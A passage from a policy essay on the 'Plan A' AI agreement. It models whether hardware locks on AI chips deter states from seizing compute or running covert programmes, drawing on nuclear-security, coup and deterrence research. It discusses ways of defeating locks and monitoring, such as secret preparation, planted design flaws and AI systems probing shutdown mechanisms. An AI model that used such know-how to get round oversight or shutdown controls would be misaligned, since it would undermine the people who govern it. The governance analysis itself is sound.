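The word "unambiguous" in the estimate matters for deterrence. Nobody can dispute that troops have occupied a data centre, but an odd customs record or a building that uses too much electricity may have an innocent explanation. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest steps that range from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary pauses of data centres and partial penalties. A state that expects a request for clarification has less to fear than one that expects sanctions the next morning, so the loss of 40 in the example may overstate what the first state expects to lose.

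### Why a hidden programme may be a poor substitute

Defenders of Plan A reply that a hidden project would be too slow to be worth much. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, discusses a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better successors. In the same scenario, companies racing without restrictions would be about a year from one when the deal begins.

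The difference comes mainly from computing power. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly 100 million were going to AI research worldwide before the deal. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the group's model lists three constraints on a hidden project: it would have trouble staying undetected, it could not easily use the best legal AI systems for its research because auditors monitor what those systems do, and it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. In the group's model, a hidden project has about a 10 per cent chance of building AI as good as the top human experts, undetected, before 2040.

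A 10 per cent chance of success makes a covert programme look much worse than it did in the example. If others caught every failed project, and the state lost 40 each time, the prize would have to be worth more than 410 to justify the attempt. If they caught only half of the failures, it would have to be worth more than 230. In the example, immediate use of all the seized chips was worth only 100. However, the 10 per cent is a modelling estimate by the plan's own proponents, who acknowledge that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

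Slow progress also makes a project harder to hide, because the risk of exposure accumulates. A 1 per cent chance of discovery each month becomes a 70 per cent chance over ten years. Complying becomes the better choice once the total risk reaches 36 per cent. To stay below that, a ten-year project would have to keep its monthly risk under about 0.4 per cent, and a two-year project under about 1.8 per cent. The lock would have moved the state from an open seizure with a 12-month delay to a secret one with a ten-year delay.

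A covert route is also vulnerable because of the people it involves. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence could expose any of the four kinds of violation, including a hidden data centre. These methods would need little new technology, although how well they work depends on how many accomplices a state needs and how loyal they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking that states comply with limits on AI research, with a separate category for detecting covert projects. Methods that expose covert projects could deter more than any improvement to the lock, because they raise the chance of detection where it is lowest.

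Fear of discovery may deter a state from the covert route, as delay deters it from open seizure. If others would treat a hidden programme as proof of bad faith and end the agreement, the loss might be 100 instead of 40. A state would then comply if it put the chance of detection above 19 per cent. The pessimists' case therefore holds only if the state thinks it can keep the programme secret for years or expects to be forgiven if caught.

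Such a state would find hiding easier as time went on. Alexander concedes that models which now need city-sized data centres might eventually need only academic hardware, and then a few scattered supercomputers would be enough. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if computing power grows during a pause, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner. Published research would also help a covert project, which could copy the algorithms that Plan A requires companies to disclose. Partly for this reason, Plan A aims to get most further progress from larger numbers of chips, which a covert project cannot copy.

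### The chips that everyone can see

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that large stocks of restricted computing power could make a breakdown of the agreement much worse. Under Plan A, software progress pauses in about 2030, but computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder.

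The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would run about 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033, after a hundredfold increase, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. One that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks in 2033, or within a day in 2040. A state that broke the deal could also use every algorithm that companies had made public and regulators had banned.

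Plan A tries to prevent this with what amounts to a compute lock. The United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where the chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China puts its own in Canada, where the chips need the same messages from the United States. If either country detects a violation, it stops sending messages and destroys the other's data centres.

Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough, partly because of secret preparation. A state might have disabled the shutdown mechanisms or compromised the monitoring before anyone noticed a violation. By then it might also have millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere have guardrails against such work. If the guardrails failed, the 30 per cent risk of discovery in the example could be an overestimate, because a state that used AI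 systems to prepare would need fewer people who might talk.

Growth in computing power also makes the delay itself more important. After a seizure, others have until the chips work and the state has used them to gain a decisive advantage. If the chips need $G$ months to produce that advantage once the lock is defeated, the earlier response window of $T - D$ becomes

$$W = T + G - D.$$

If others notice a seizure at once, a 12-month lock and a year-long intelligence explosion give them 24 months to respond. If the explosion takes only a day, they have 12 months, three months if the state has prepared, or one day if it has disabled the lock completely.

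Davidson leans towards the opposite policy, at least at first, of stopping the growth in computing power and letting software improve slowly. There would then be fewer chips to seize or redirect, but better software would probably leak to covert projects. In the example, if growth in the governed stock triples the value of the seized chips to 300, preparing and then seizing them is worth 116 instead of 21. If leaked software doubles the covert prize to 60, a hidden programme is worth more than complying until the chance of detection reaches 55 per cent, instead of 36 per cent. Davidson suggests reducing the leaks by improving information security and favouring algorithms that work only on very large numbers of chips or on hardware that covert projects do not have.

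A lock may also give a state a reason to hide chips as insurance. The defender of Plan A who gave a hidden project about a 10 per cent chance of success also gave the deal about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or badly degrading by 2040. If that happened and foreign keyholders stopped signing, a state's governed chips would be useless until its engineers defeated the lock, while any ordinary chips it had hidden would still work. Plan A partly addresses this by letting countries keep some chips in "cold storage", which, as Davidson notes, the other side's threat of destruction does not cover. A state with an open reserve has less need for a secret one, but it could also use the open reserve if it broke the deal.

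## The case that delay matters more after a seizure begins

Some governments will seize governed chips even if they expect a long wait. One may want the computing power badly enough to accept the risk, and another may have a ruler who expects prison anyway. A lock can still be useful against them, because it gives others time to stop a state that holds the building but cannot yet run the chips. Gan similarly separates stopping breakouts from deterring them, and a branch of engineering focuses on stopping them.

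### Delay after the alarm

Engineers who protect nuclear material from theft assume that an attacker has already decided to come. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of slides from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists two ways to prevent theft: deterring attackers by making a facility look too hard to beat, and defeating those who come. The slides concentrate on the second because deterrence is "impossible to measure". The speaker's notes add that no "sane adversary" had ever attacked a facility. The absence of attacks could mean that fences and guards deterred people, or that hardly anyone wanted to steal nuclear material. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Module 5*, part of a training course from another government laboratory, warns that deterrence does not work on every adversary.

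To defeat an attacker, a facility needs sensors to detect the intrusion, barriers to slow it down and guards to respond. Barriers alone will not stop anyone who has enough time and the right tools. According to Sandia National Laboratories, delay is effective "only after detection is accomplished". Oak Ridge National Laboratory writes that "delay before detection is deterrence." A thief may decide not to try because an outer wall would take too long to get through, but if he tries and nobody notices, the time he spends on the wall doesn't help the guards. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *M5-C* (2025), a course on protecting research reactors from sabotage, lists "delay after detection" among its rules for barriers.

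The test in *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) is whether, once a sensor first detects the attacker, the guards can respond before the attacker finishes. The critical detection point is the last place on the attacker's route where detection still leaves the guards enough time. Beyond that point, even a sensor that works perfectly may detect the attacker too late for the guards to stop the attack.

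Suppose a thief needs 12 minutes to steal material from a vault, and the guards need eight minutes to reach him after an alarm.

| Step | Minutes it takes | Minutes left when it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 1 | 12 |
| Cross the yard | 1 | 11 |
| Break through the outer door | 4 | 10 |
| Open the vault | 5 | 6 |
| Carry the material out | 1 | 1 |

The critical detection point in this example is the outer door. The guards arrive with two minutes to spare if an alarm sounds when the thief starts breaking through that door, but two minutes late if the first working alarm is on the vault.

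Suppose the owner of the building can afford enough steel to add six minutes to one of these steps, and the only working alarm is on the vault. Steel on the outer door lengthens the whole theft to 18 minutes, but the thief still has six minutes' work left when the alarm sounds, so the guards arrive as late as before. The same steel on the vault leaves him 12 minutes' work, and the guards arrive four minutes before he finishes. Sandia National Laboratories therefore recommends placing detection near the perimeter and delay near the target.

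### Open seizures and prepared ones

When a state seizes compute openly, others learn of it while nearly all of the lock's delay is still to come.

However, governments' response times are less predictable than guards'. In the earlier example, other governments stop an attempt at a steady rate of 0.10 a month. This takes them ten months on average, but they might act in the first week or not for years. The yes-or-no test for the vault therefore becomes a probability that rises with the length of the response window, reaching 50% at about seven months.

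Sandia National Laboratories also advises designers to assume that an attacker will use covert tactics until someone detects him and then switch to overt ones. A state that worked on the lock in secret before sending in troops would follow this pattern. If the engineers in the earlier example started nine months before the troops moved, their preparation would cut the delay after the seizure from 12 months to three.

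| When others first notice | Months left before the chips run | Chance that others stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The secret work begins | 12 | 70% |
| Five months into the secret work | 7 | 50% |
| Troops take the building | 3 | 26% |
| The chips start running | 0 | 0% |

In every row, the engineers need 12 months to do the work. To have at least an even chance of stopping the attempt, other governments must detect it no later than five months into the secret work, which is four months before any soldiers appear. If they detect it only when troops take the building, the warning comes as late as the vault alarm.

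Other governments would probably react less firmly to secret work than to an occupation, although the table is based on the assumption that they would react equally firmly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory does not count an alarm as detection until someone has judged whether it is genuine. A report that a government's engineers are studying the chips would need the same judgement, and each month that other governments spent arguing about it would leave them a month less to respond.

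Even so, a lock has some value against a state that has prepared for it. In the earlier example, others have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the preparation and ending the plan there. If they miss it, they have a 26 per cent chance of stopping the seizure after the troops move. Their overall chance of stopping the plan is about 48 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a seizure without preparation.

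If a state uses undeclared chips instead, others may not detect them until the chips have served their purpose.

Given this timeline, designers can also measure a lock's strength by how much of the work to defeat it must wait until after the seizure begins. A lock that takes 12 months to defeat, nine of them in a secret laboratory beforehand, gives others a 26 per cent chance once the seizure begins. A weaker lock that takes six months, all of it on the seized chips, gives them a 45 per cent chance. Inspectors could also help by regularly checking declared chips for signs of tampering, which would raise the alarm earlier.

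Responders have to succeed as well as arrive in time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory measures a system's effectiveness as the probability of interruption (the guards reach the thief in time) multiplied by the probability of neutralisation (they then defeat the thief). The monthly rate of 0.10 in the example combines the two. It could mean that others act at a monthly rate of 0.20 but half of their actions fail. If they can keep trying, a 12-month lock still gives them a 70 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. If they have only one chance, perhaps because the state moves the chips underground after a failed air strike, the same lock gives them a 45 per cent chance, and even a much longer one could not raise it above 50 per cent.

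Aragon calls neutralisation "very difficult to measure" and lists exercises, expert judgement and computer simulation as ways to estimate it. Nobody has comparable estimates for a group of governments trying to take a data centre away from another state.

### States that a lock stops without deterring

In the earlier example, open seizure was still worth 18 to the state with a six-month lock, so the lock would not deter it. But the lock would give others time to act, and they would stop the state from succeeding 45 per cent of the time. Without a lock, the state could use the chips at once, leaving others no time to act.

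A stronger lock likewise fails to deter a more determined state. If immediate use of the chips is worth 200 instead of 100, seizing them is still worth about 4 with a 12-month delay. The state therefore tries to seize them, and others stop it 70 per cent of the time.

The next table keeps the rest of the example unchanged and shows how highly other states must value immediate use of the chips before they will seize them.

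| Expected delay | States go ahead if immediate use is worth more than | Chance that others stop those that do |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 10 | 0% |
| 1 month | 16 | 10% |
| 6 months | 61 | 45% |
| 12 months | 181 | 70% |
| 24 months | 1,050 | 91% |

Whether delay prevents more successful seizures before or after they begin depends on how much the states involved value immediate use of the chips. If four states value it at 50, 100, 200 and 400, all four seize the chips and succeed when there is no lock. A 12-month lock deters two, and other parties stop an average of 1.4 of the remaining two, so deterrence prevents more successful seizures. A six-month lock deters only one, and other parties stop 1.35 of the remaining three. If the four states instead value immediate use at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, a 12-month lock deters none, and other parties stop 2.8.

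The argument that delay matters more after a seizure begins is therefore strongest for people who expect advanced AI to be very valuable, because they are worried about states near the top of this scale. With a 12-month lock, other states would also stop 70 per cent of attempts by a desperate leader whom no delay deters, or by a government that wrongly expects to break the lock in a month.

A lock helps much less against a great power that others are afraid to confront. At the monthly rate of 0.02 used earlier for such a state, others have only a 21 per cent chance of stopping it during a 12-month delay. Their fear makes the state hard both to deter and to stop. A national leadership that quickly replaces its domestic opponents is also hard to deter and stop, because few opponents remain in a position to act against it.

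### Rival forces and coups

No state has yet had to decide whether to seize locked chips, but many rulers have put obstacles in the way of their own soldiers. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studies whether one such obstacle, counterbalancing, prevents military coups. A ruler who counterbalances divides armed power among competing organisations (De Bruin, interview with Hamilton College, 2020). A presidential guard, militarised police force or militia reports to the ruler separately from the army and has access to the places that plotters would need to take. Like a lock on a chip, counterbalancing cannot stop soldiers from making the first move, but it makes the rest of the coup harder.

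De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, describes using more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Details of each force's command, staffing, equipment and deployment showed which ones could realistically have fought the army. Many earlier studies had looked at rulers who counterbalanced the army with rival forces and stayed in power, which made it hard to know whether those forces had kept them there. De Bruin also included rulers who counterbalanced and lost power.

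*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combined statistics with sixteen case studies and found that counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

Rival forces could have helped defeat coups by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, since commanders who rarely meet cannot easily conspire. They could also have given some soldiers a reason to fight back, because a new regime might demote or disband them. De Bruin found that resistance mattered more, based on case studies of 12 failed coups and four successful ones, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book. This fits what physical-protection engineers teach about obstacles, which are useful mainly when somebody is ready to respond.

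The rise in coup attempts after a ruler creates a new force is harder to interpret. De Bruin attributes it to resentment in the army, but a ruler who already fears a coup is also more likely to create such a force. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that the data cannot rule out this second explanation. The kind of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of an attempt in the next year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no significant association with that risk.

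The lower success rate also needs careful interpretation, because it is a share of attempts. Suppose five out of ten coups succeed, and a new militia then provokes angry, badly prepared officers into four more attempts, all of which fail. The success rate falls from 50 to 36 per cent, even though the militia has not saved any government. De Bruin's evidence of soldiers resisting makes it unlikely that extra failed attempts are the whole explanation.

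Plotters' choices could also bias the result the other way, making rival forces look less effective than they are. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, argues that plotters act mainly when the odds are good, so the attempts on record are a selected sample. If rival forces scared off the weakest plots, that alone would have raised the success rate of the plots that went ahead. De Bruin found that they succeeded less often, so the true effect on a given plot could be larger than the measured one.

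A ruler's risk of losing power to a coup is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability that it succeeds. A measure that raises the number of attempts by half makes him safer only if it cuts their chance of success by more than a third. De Bruin warns that counterbalancing may in the end make regimes less secure. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that coups became less frequent. But the risk that a ruler would lose power to one during a long tenure did not fall, even in autocracies that had taken precautions.

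### Studies that find fewer attempts

Other researchers have found the deterrent effect that De Bruin did not. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) applied a selection model to a global sample from 1961 to 2000 to analyse together whether soldiers attempt a coup and whether the attempt succeeds. Coups appeared to be deterred both by structural obstacles, such as counterbalancing, and by "spoils", the money and equipment that keep an army content. For governed chips, the nearest thing to spoils would be to make compliance worth more, perhaps by guaranteeing a state a generous supply of licensed computing power.

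But Powell's result for obstacles depends on how they are measured. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) summarises the result as follows: the presence of paramilitary forces was associated with fewer attempts and a lower success rate, while the number of separate ground forces had no significant relationship with either.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, offer one reason why results might conflict. They argue that dividing the armed forces reduces the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong organisations, and that dividing them further raises it again. Their data from 1975 to 1999 supported this pattern for coup attempts but not for coup outcomes, almost the reverse of De Bruin's result.

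Jin tried to avoid choosing a single measure by combining 16 indicators into one score. The indicators cover several types of security force, civilian control of ministries, purges of officers and cuts in military spending. The sample has 76 countries between 1965 and 2005, and the scores run from about −1.8 to 1.9. A score one point higher was associated with roughly 35 per cent lower odds of a coup attempt in a given year and a similar reduction in the odds of a successful coup. After Jin adjusted for democracy and income per head, only the effect on attempts remained statistically significant.

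Jin's test of success includes years in which nobody attempted a coup, so it estimates how likely a successful coup is overall. De Bruin estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed once it has begun. A measure that only deterred plotters would do well on Jin's test and badly on De Bruin's.

| Study | Period and sample | Coup attempts | Coup success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Fifty years, 110 countries | No fewer, and more likely in the year after a new force appears | Less likely |
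| Powell | 1961–2000, global | Fewer with paramilitary forces, no clear effect from the number of ground forces | Same pattern |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Fewest with about two equal forces | No clear pattern |
| Jin | 1965–2005, 76 countries | Fewer | Less likely, but not clearly so after adjustment |

Gutmann, a University of Hamburg researcher who reviewed De Bruin's book, agrees with De Bruin about attempts. Earlier research had already left Gutmann unconvinced that counterbalancing prevents them. But Gutmann wanted to see how the result for success would change with other measures, which seems a fair request. De Bruin's data are more detailed than those behind most earlier work, and they show that an obstacle can make attempts fail without making them rarer. The rival studies disagree too much to treat this as the usual outcome.

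### How far coup plotters resemble a state

A coup, like a prepared seizure of chips, starts with secret planning, followed by an open move that others try to reverse. According to De Bruin's book, as quoted in The Strategy Bridge, plotters who coordinate well enough in advance may need no visible troop movements and can just announce that they have taken power. Similarly, a state that had already defeated the lock could switch on the chips the day it took the building.

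Coup plotters usually win or lose within days, so the people who stop them have to be armed and nearby. A lock on seized chips that held for months would give distant governments time to negotiate and the seizing state time to change its mind. Officers who fail in a coup may face execution, so they have little reason to give up halfway, whereas a government could return the chips in exchange for concessions. The coup record may therefore understate how many seizures would end before the lock failed.

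In another respect, the comparison with coups may overstate the lock's value. Members of a presidential guard who resist a coup are defending their jobs and perhaps their lives. A foreign government that holds a key may have much less at stake, and refusing to sign licences is a far smaller commitment than fighting.

The record also lacks cases like the state that most resembles a group of coup plotters, a national leadership that takes data centres from its own regulators and courts. De Bruin studied traditional military coups and excluded self-coups, in which leaders already in office seize powers that the law denies them. Taking the data centres would be much closer to a self-coup, because the leadership would already command the army.

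Resisting a seizure can also lead to more violence. The Strategy Bridge reports De Bruin's finding that armed counterweights make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin's book compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that escalated. A long delay after a seizure of chips would give others time to respond, but some responses, such as bombing a data centre, could start a war. Even if a lock reduced the number of successful seizures, it could make the failed ones more violent.

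The rise in attempts after a ruler creates a new force may also have a parallel. A government might resent foreign control over hardware it paid for, or decide to act before the locked chips arrive, while much of the hardware in its data centres still runs without anyone's permission.

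## Whether a state would believe the lock will hold for months

In the examples so far, the state expects a particular delay, such as 12 months, with no explanation of how it arrived at that estimate. In practice, a leader considering a seizure would ask the government's own engineers how long they would need to defeat the lock, and they would have little evidence on which to base an answer.

### Evidence on how long a lock would hold

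Petrie's confidence in the embedded lock comes from the number of blocks, not from tests. In computer security, the defender usually has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that thousands of separate blocks reverse this, because an attacker gains almost nothing by defeating one of them. This gives a government reason to expect that defeating the lock would be slow, but no way to estimate how long it would take.

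The only time estimate in Petrie's paper is about a year, and it applies to one variant of the block, which relies on a stored secret instead of cryptography. That is how long it would take to guess a valid licence after five years of use, with a one-second wait built into each of about $2^{25}$ attempts, but a state would look for a faster method than guessing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. It rates off-switches like Petrie's as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A quorum of keyholders is a form of cryptographic control shared among several parties, which gets the lowest rating, "speculative".

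Ansari also sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in software, and existing techniques can in principle handle them. Well-funded private groups could also attack some chips physically, and Ansari doubts that blocks of 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the protections that smartcards and payment terminals have turned out to need. Governments with specialist semiconductor laboratories could take apart and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they would do this to thousands. The more serious danger from a government is a flaw planted during design or manufacture, because a whole production run would share it.

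Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find, much as IAEA safeguards do. Tamper evidence helps against a state that wants to cheat unnoticed, but it adds nothing in an open seizure, which everyone already knows about. Petrie and Aarne (2025) draw the same distinction in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and against a state acting openly they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before anyone gets past the lock. If it worked reliably, the state would have only disabled chips at the end of its wait.

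Such enclosures exist for small security devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American government standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But they think nation-states can probably compromise the best enclosures now available, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the current version of the standard was not written with nation-states explicitly in mind. An AI chip is also harder to enclose than a small security device, because the enclosure must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

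Drawing on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on the powerful chips used to train AI. Much of the research concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, and much of it tries to protect the owner's secrets from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker. Some attacks are getting easier as laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, although shrinking circuits make particular parts of a chip harder to find and alter.

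Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect that without a major effort, which might mean replacing millions of chips, mechanisms built into AI chips will have "irreparable design flaws" that let a state bypass them. They suggest putting the verification in separate hardware, which designers could make secure without slowing the AI chip.

None of these works estimates, from tests or expert judgement, how many months a lock would hold against a state that had the chips. Ansari and *AI Security Priorities* both give a figure of 18 months to four years, but that is how long leading firms would need to develop the technology.

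An estimate would need at least two numbers. If engineers take $S$ months to find a method that works and can then unlock $c$ chips a month, a stock of $N$ chips takes

$$T = S + \frac{N}{c}.$$

Suppose a state has seized 100,000 chips, needs two months to find a method and can then unlock 10,000 chips a month. The delay is 12 months. With five times the staff and equipment, the delay falls to four months, and if the method works on every chip at once, it is little more than two. Petrie and Aarne list what the unlocking rate $c$ would depend on, including how often a modification succeeds, how much equipment is available and how long each chip takes. They add that a state acting openly might assign thousands of experts to the work. Nobody outside the state would know these quantities, and its own engineers might not know them until they had started.

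### Why an uncertain delay deters less

Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe two ways a state might defeat such hardware in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It might have to tamper with chips one at a time, which would be slow and labour-intensive. Or it might find a software or firmware flaw that let it unlock large numbers of chips very quickly, which they find hard to rule out. A government that can't tell which it faces has to plan for a delay that could be short or long.

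In the earlier example, a seizure was worth −17 to the state when the delay was certain to be 12 months, so it complied. Now suppose its engineers think the delay is equally likely to be three months or 21. The average delay is still 12 months, but the seizure is worth 47 if the delay is three months and −39 if it is 21. Its expected value is therefore about +4, so the state goes ahead with the seizure.

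This happens because the curve $U(T)$ is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Being nine months quicker than expected gains the state 64, while being nine months slower costs it only 22, because by then the chips have already lost most of their value and others have probably already intervened. For any curve of this shape, the average value over several possible delays is higher than the value at the average delay:

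$$E[U(T)] > U(E[T]).$$

The table keeps the average at 12 months and widens the spread.

| Possible delays, equally likely | Value of seizing | Chance that others stop the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months for certain | −17 | 70% |
| 9 or 15 months | −15 | 69% |
| 6 or 18 months | −8 | 64% |
| 3 or 21 months | +4 | 57% |
| None or 24 months | +24 | 45% |

Uncertainty about the true delay also makes a seizure more likely to succeed once it is under way, as the last column shows. In the fourth row, the state gives the lock no more weight than a delay it knew would last just under eight months. With the same uncertainty relative to the average, the lock would have to hold for an average of nearly 14 months to deter the state, instead of eight and a half.

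A small chance of opening the lock very quickly can be enough to persuade a state to seize the compute. Suppose the lock normally holds for 12 months but may contain a flaw that opens it at once. The state goes ahead if it puts the chance of such a flaw above about 16 per cent. Doubling the normal delay to 24 months raises that threshold to 32 per cent, and a lock that otherwise held for ever would raise it only to 36 per cent. If the state puts the chance higher than that, a stronger lock won't deter it, and designers can deter it only by convincing it that the flaw isn't there.

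The state may also be able to stop early. If its engineers have not succeeded after three months, it knows that it faces the 21-month delay, and it could return the chips to avoid the remaining risk. If others accepted the return and imposed no further penalty, this option would raise the value of the even gamble from 4 to about 13.

These figures assume that leaders care only about the average outcome. A cautious government might fear being stuck under sanctions for 21 months more than it hopes for a quick success, so doubt about how long the lock will hold could deter it further. This is much less likely to apply to a leader who already faces ruin.

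A state's hopes of a quick success also depend on what happens to its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie model a race between two blocs in which keeping an agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing to either side. If $p$ is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement goes on to win, breaking it is worth

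$$1.5 \times 0.9 \times p,$$

which exceeds 1 only if $p$ is above 0.74. Where rivals notice quickly and are free to race too, $p$ stays near one half and the agreement holds. But if a state has found a fast way through its own locks while its rivals' chips are still locked, it might put $p$ at 0.9, and then breaking the agreement is worth 1.2. If it also held a key, it could refuse to approve its rivals' use. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements that verify what chips are doing to be more stable than agreements that lock them.

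### Attackers who expect a quick victory

Military history offers some evidence on whether governments hold back when they expect success to take a long time. In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the political scientist John Mearsheimer examined crises that led to major non-nuclear wars, including Allied and German decisions in 1939 and 1940 and the wars between Israel and Egypt. *Conventional Deterrence Redux* (Mueller 2018) summarizes his main finding as that modern states rarely start a war against each other unless they see a way to win quickly and with fairly small losses. If they expect a long struggle, they generally don't attack, even when they think they would eventually win.

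A state facing a lock is in a similar position, since it can expect working chips eventually but not soon. Mearsheimer's finding is probably the best historical support for the idea that expected delay deters. But a long war takes lives and money every month, whereas waiting for engineers does a state little harm unless other governments penalize it. The states Mearsheimer studied may have been avoiding the losses of a long war more than the wait.

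The German case shows how a judgement about time can stop an attack and later permit it. Hitler wanted to attack France soon after Poland fell in September 1939. In a 2018 interview about his book *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer said the German generals at first prevented the attack because they were not confident it would succeed. Germany attacked the following May with a new plan for a rapid armoured breakthrough, and France signed an armistice within seven weeks. France's defences had looked strong enough to deter an attack until Germany had a plan for getting past them quickly. A lock could likewise stop deterring a state that finds a quick way past it.

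Mearsheimer names two exceptions, Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 and Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973. He says that in both cases leaders thought military success unlikely but went to war anyway because their political reasons were so strong. Egypt fought for limited aims. A state might likewise seize chips it doubts it can unlock, to bargain with them.

Japan is also a well-documented case of a government that misjudged how long its attack would take, though Mueller and Mearsheimer read the case differently. According to Mueller, Japanese leaders could not bear to call off their war in China, so they embraced the idea that a series of lightning attacks would quickly demoralise the Americans and the British into an armistice. The war went on until August 1945 and ended in Japan's defeat. If the leaders knew the odds, as Mearsheimer argues, better information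 about American strength would not have stopped them. On Mueller's account, they believed in a short war because they needed to, and only very strong evidence would have changed their minds.

Mueller argues that a defender should put an easy victory out of an attacker's reach and also ensure that no enthusiastic general can persuade the attacker's leaders that he knows how to win one. For governed chips, the equivalent of that general would be a chief engineer who promises to open the lock in a few weeks. A leader who badly wants the computing power will be inclined to believe the promise, and officials who doubt it may keep quiet.

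Later critics have questioned how well outsiders can make such judgements. Mearsheimer's argument that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in Central Europe started a debate that lasted several years. An article in Military Strategy Magazine uses his analysis as an example of how hard it is to assess a defence from a purely academic standpoint, and argues that most studies of the time did not consider how NATO's actual policies, forces and plans would have shaped its overall capability. Anyone estimating how long a lock would hold has the same problem, because the answer depends on laboratories and staff that the state keeps secret.

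The main finding is also limited because it describes only what attackers usually believed before they attacked. Mueller points out that many states that could have won quickly stayed at peace. Expecting a quick win is close to necessary for war but far from sufficient. So a short expected delay doesn't mean that a state will seize the chips, though a long one is some reason to think it won't.

### Publishing or concealing the lock's strength

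A strong lock can't deter a state that has no reason to believe in its strength, but publishing how the lock performed in tests might help the state defeat it. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of secure hardware commonly keep their protections secret, because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. Little public information exists about even the four top-rated products.

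The running example suggests how much delay a designer could give up by publishing tests and still deter seizure. Suppose the lock would hold for 12 months, but the state doesn't know this and thinks three months and 21 months are equally likely. It seizes the compute. If published tests convince the state of the lock's true strength but help its engineers save two months, it expects a delay of ten months. Seizure is then worth −8, and the state complies. The tests could shorten the delay by up to three and a half months before deterrence failed.

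Openness about the lock is a disadvantage when deterrence fails. If a desperate leader went ahead regardless, other governments would have ten months to stop the attempt instead of 12, which would lower their chance of success from 70 to 63 per cent. A designer who cares mainly about stopping seizures already under way therefore has more reason for secrecy than one who hopes to deter them.

This assumes that the tests go well. If they showed that the lock would hold for only six months, a state that read the published results would learn that seizure was worth 18 months. Designers of weak locks therefore have a reason to hide their results, and a state that understands this will take silence as a sign that the lock is weak. Bluffing works only until the state draws that conclusion or tests the lock itself.

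States subject to the locks would probably insist on inspecting them anyway. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that all parties would trust such devices only if they were fully open source, auditable, and able to resist tampering by states. It concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie think a patient design process, open to expert review, would produce much more secure chips than commercial firms do when hurrying to beat competitors. They also propose letting security researchers try to defeat randomly chosen devices.

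Random sampling would help against the planted flaws that worry Ansari. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in every thousand in great detail. If somebody had slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If 10,000 chips were compromised, sampling would almost certainly detect the tampering. Sampling is less useful if the flaw is part of the official design, because every chip would match the plans. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A state that had planted such a weakness would expect almost no delay, while everyone else relied on the published tests.

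A compromise would be to publish the cryptography in full, since good cryptography stays secure when everyone knows how it works, and to release only the results of the physical tests: who tried, with what budget, for how long and how far they got. But if a team of 20 fails in six months, that shows only that a team of 20 needs longer, so a government that can assign thousands of people might reasonably discount the result. It might be more convinced if its own experts failed, which is an argument for letting each government test sample chips under supervision.

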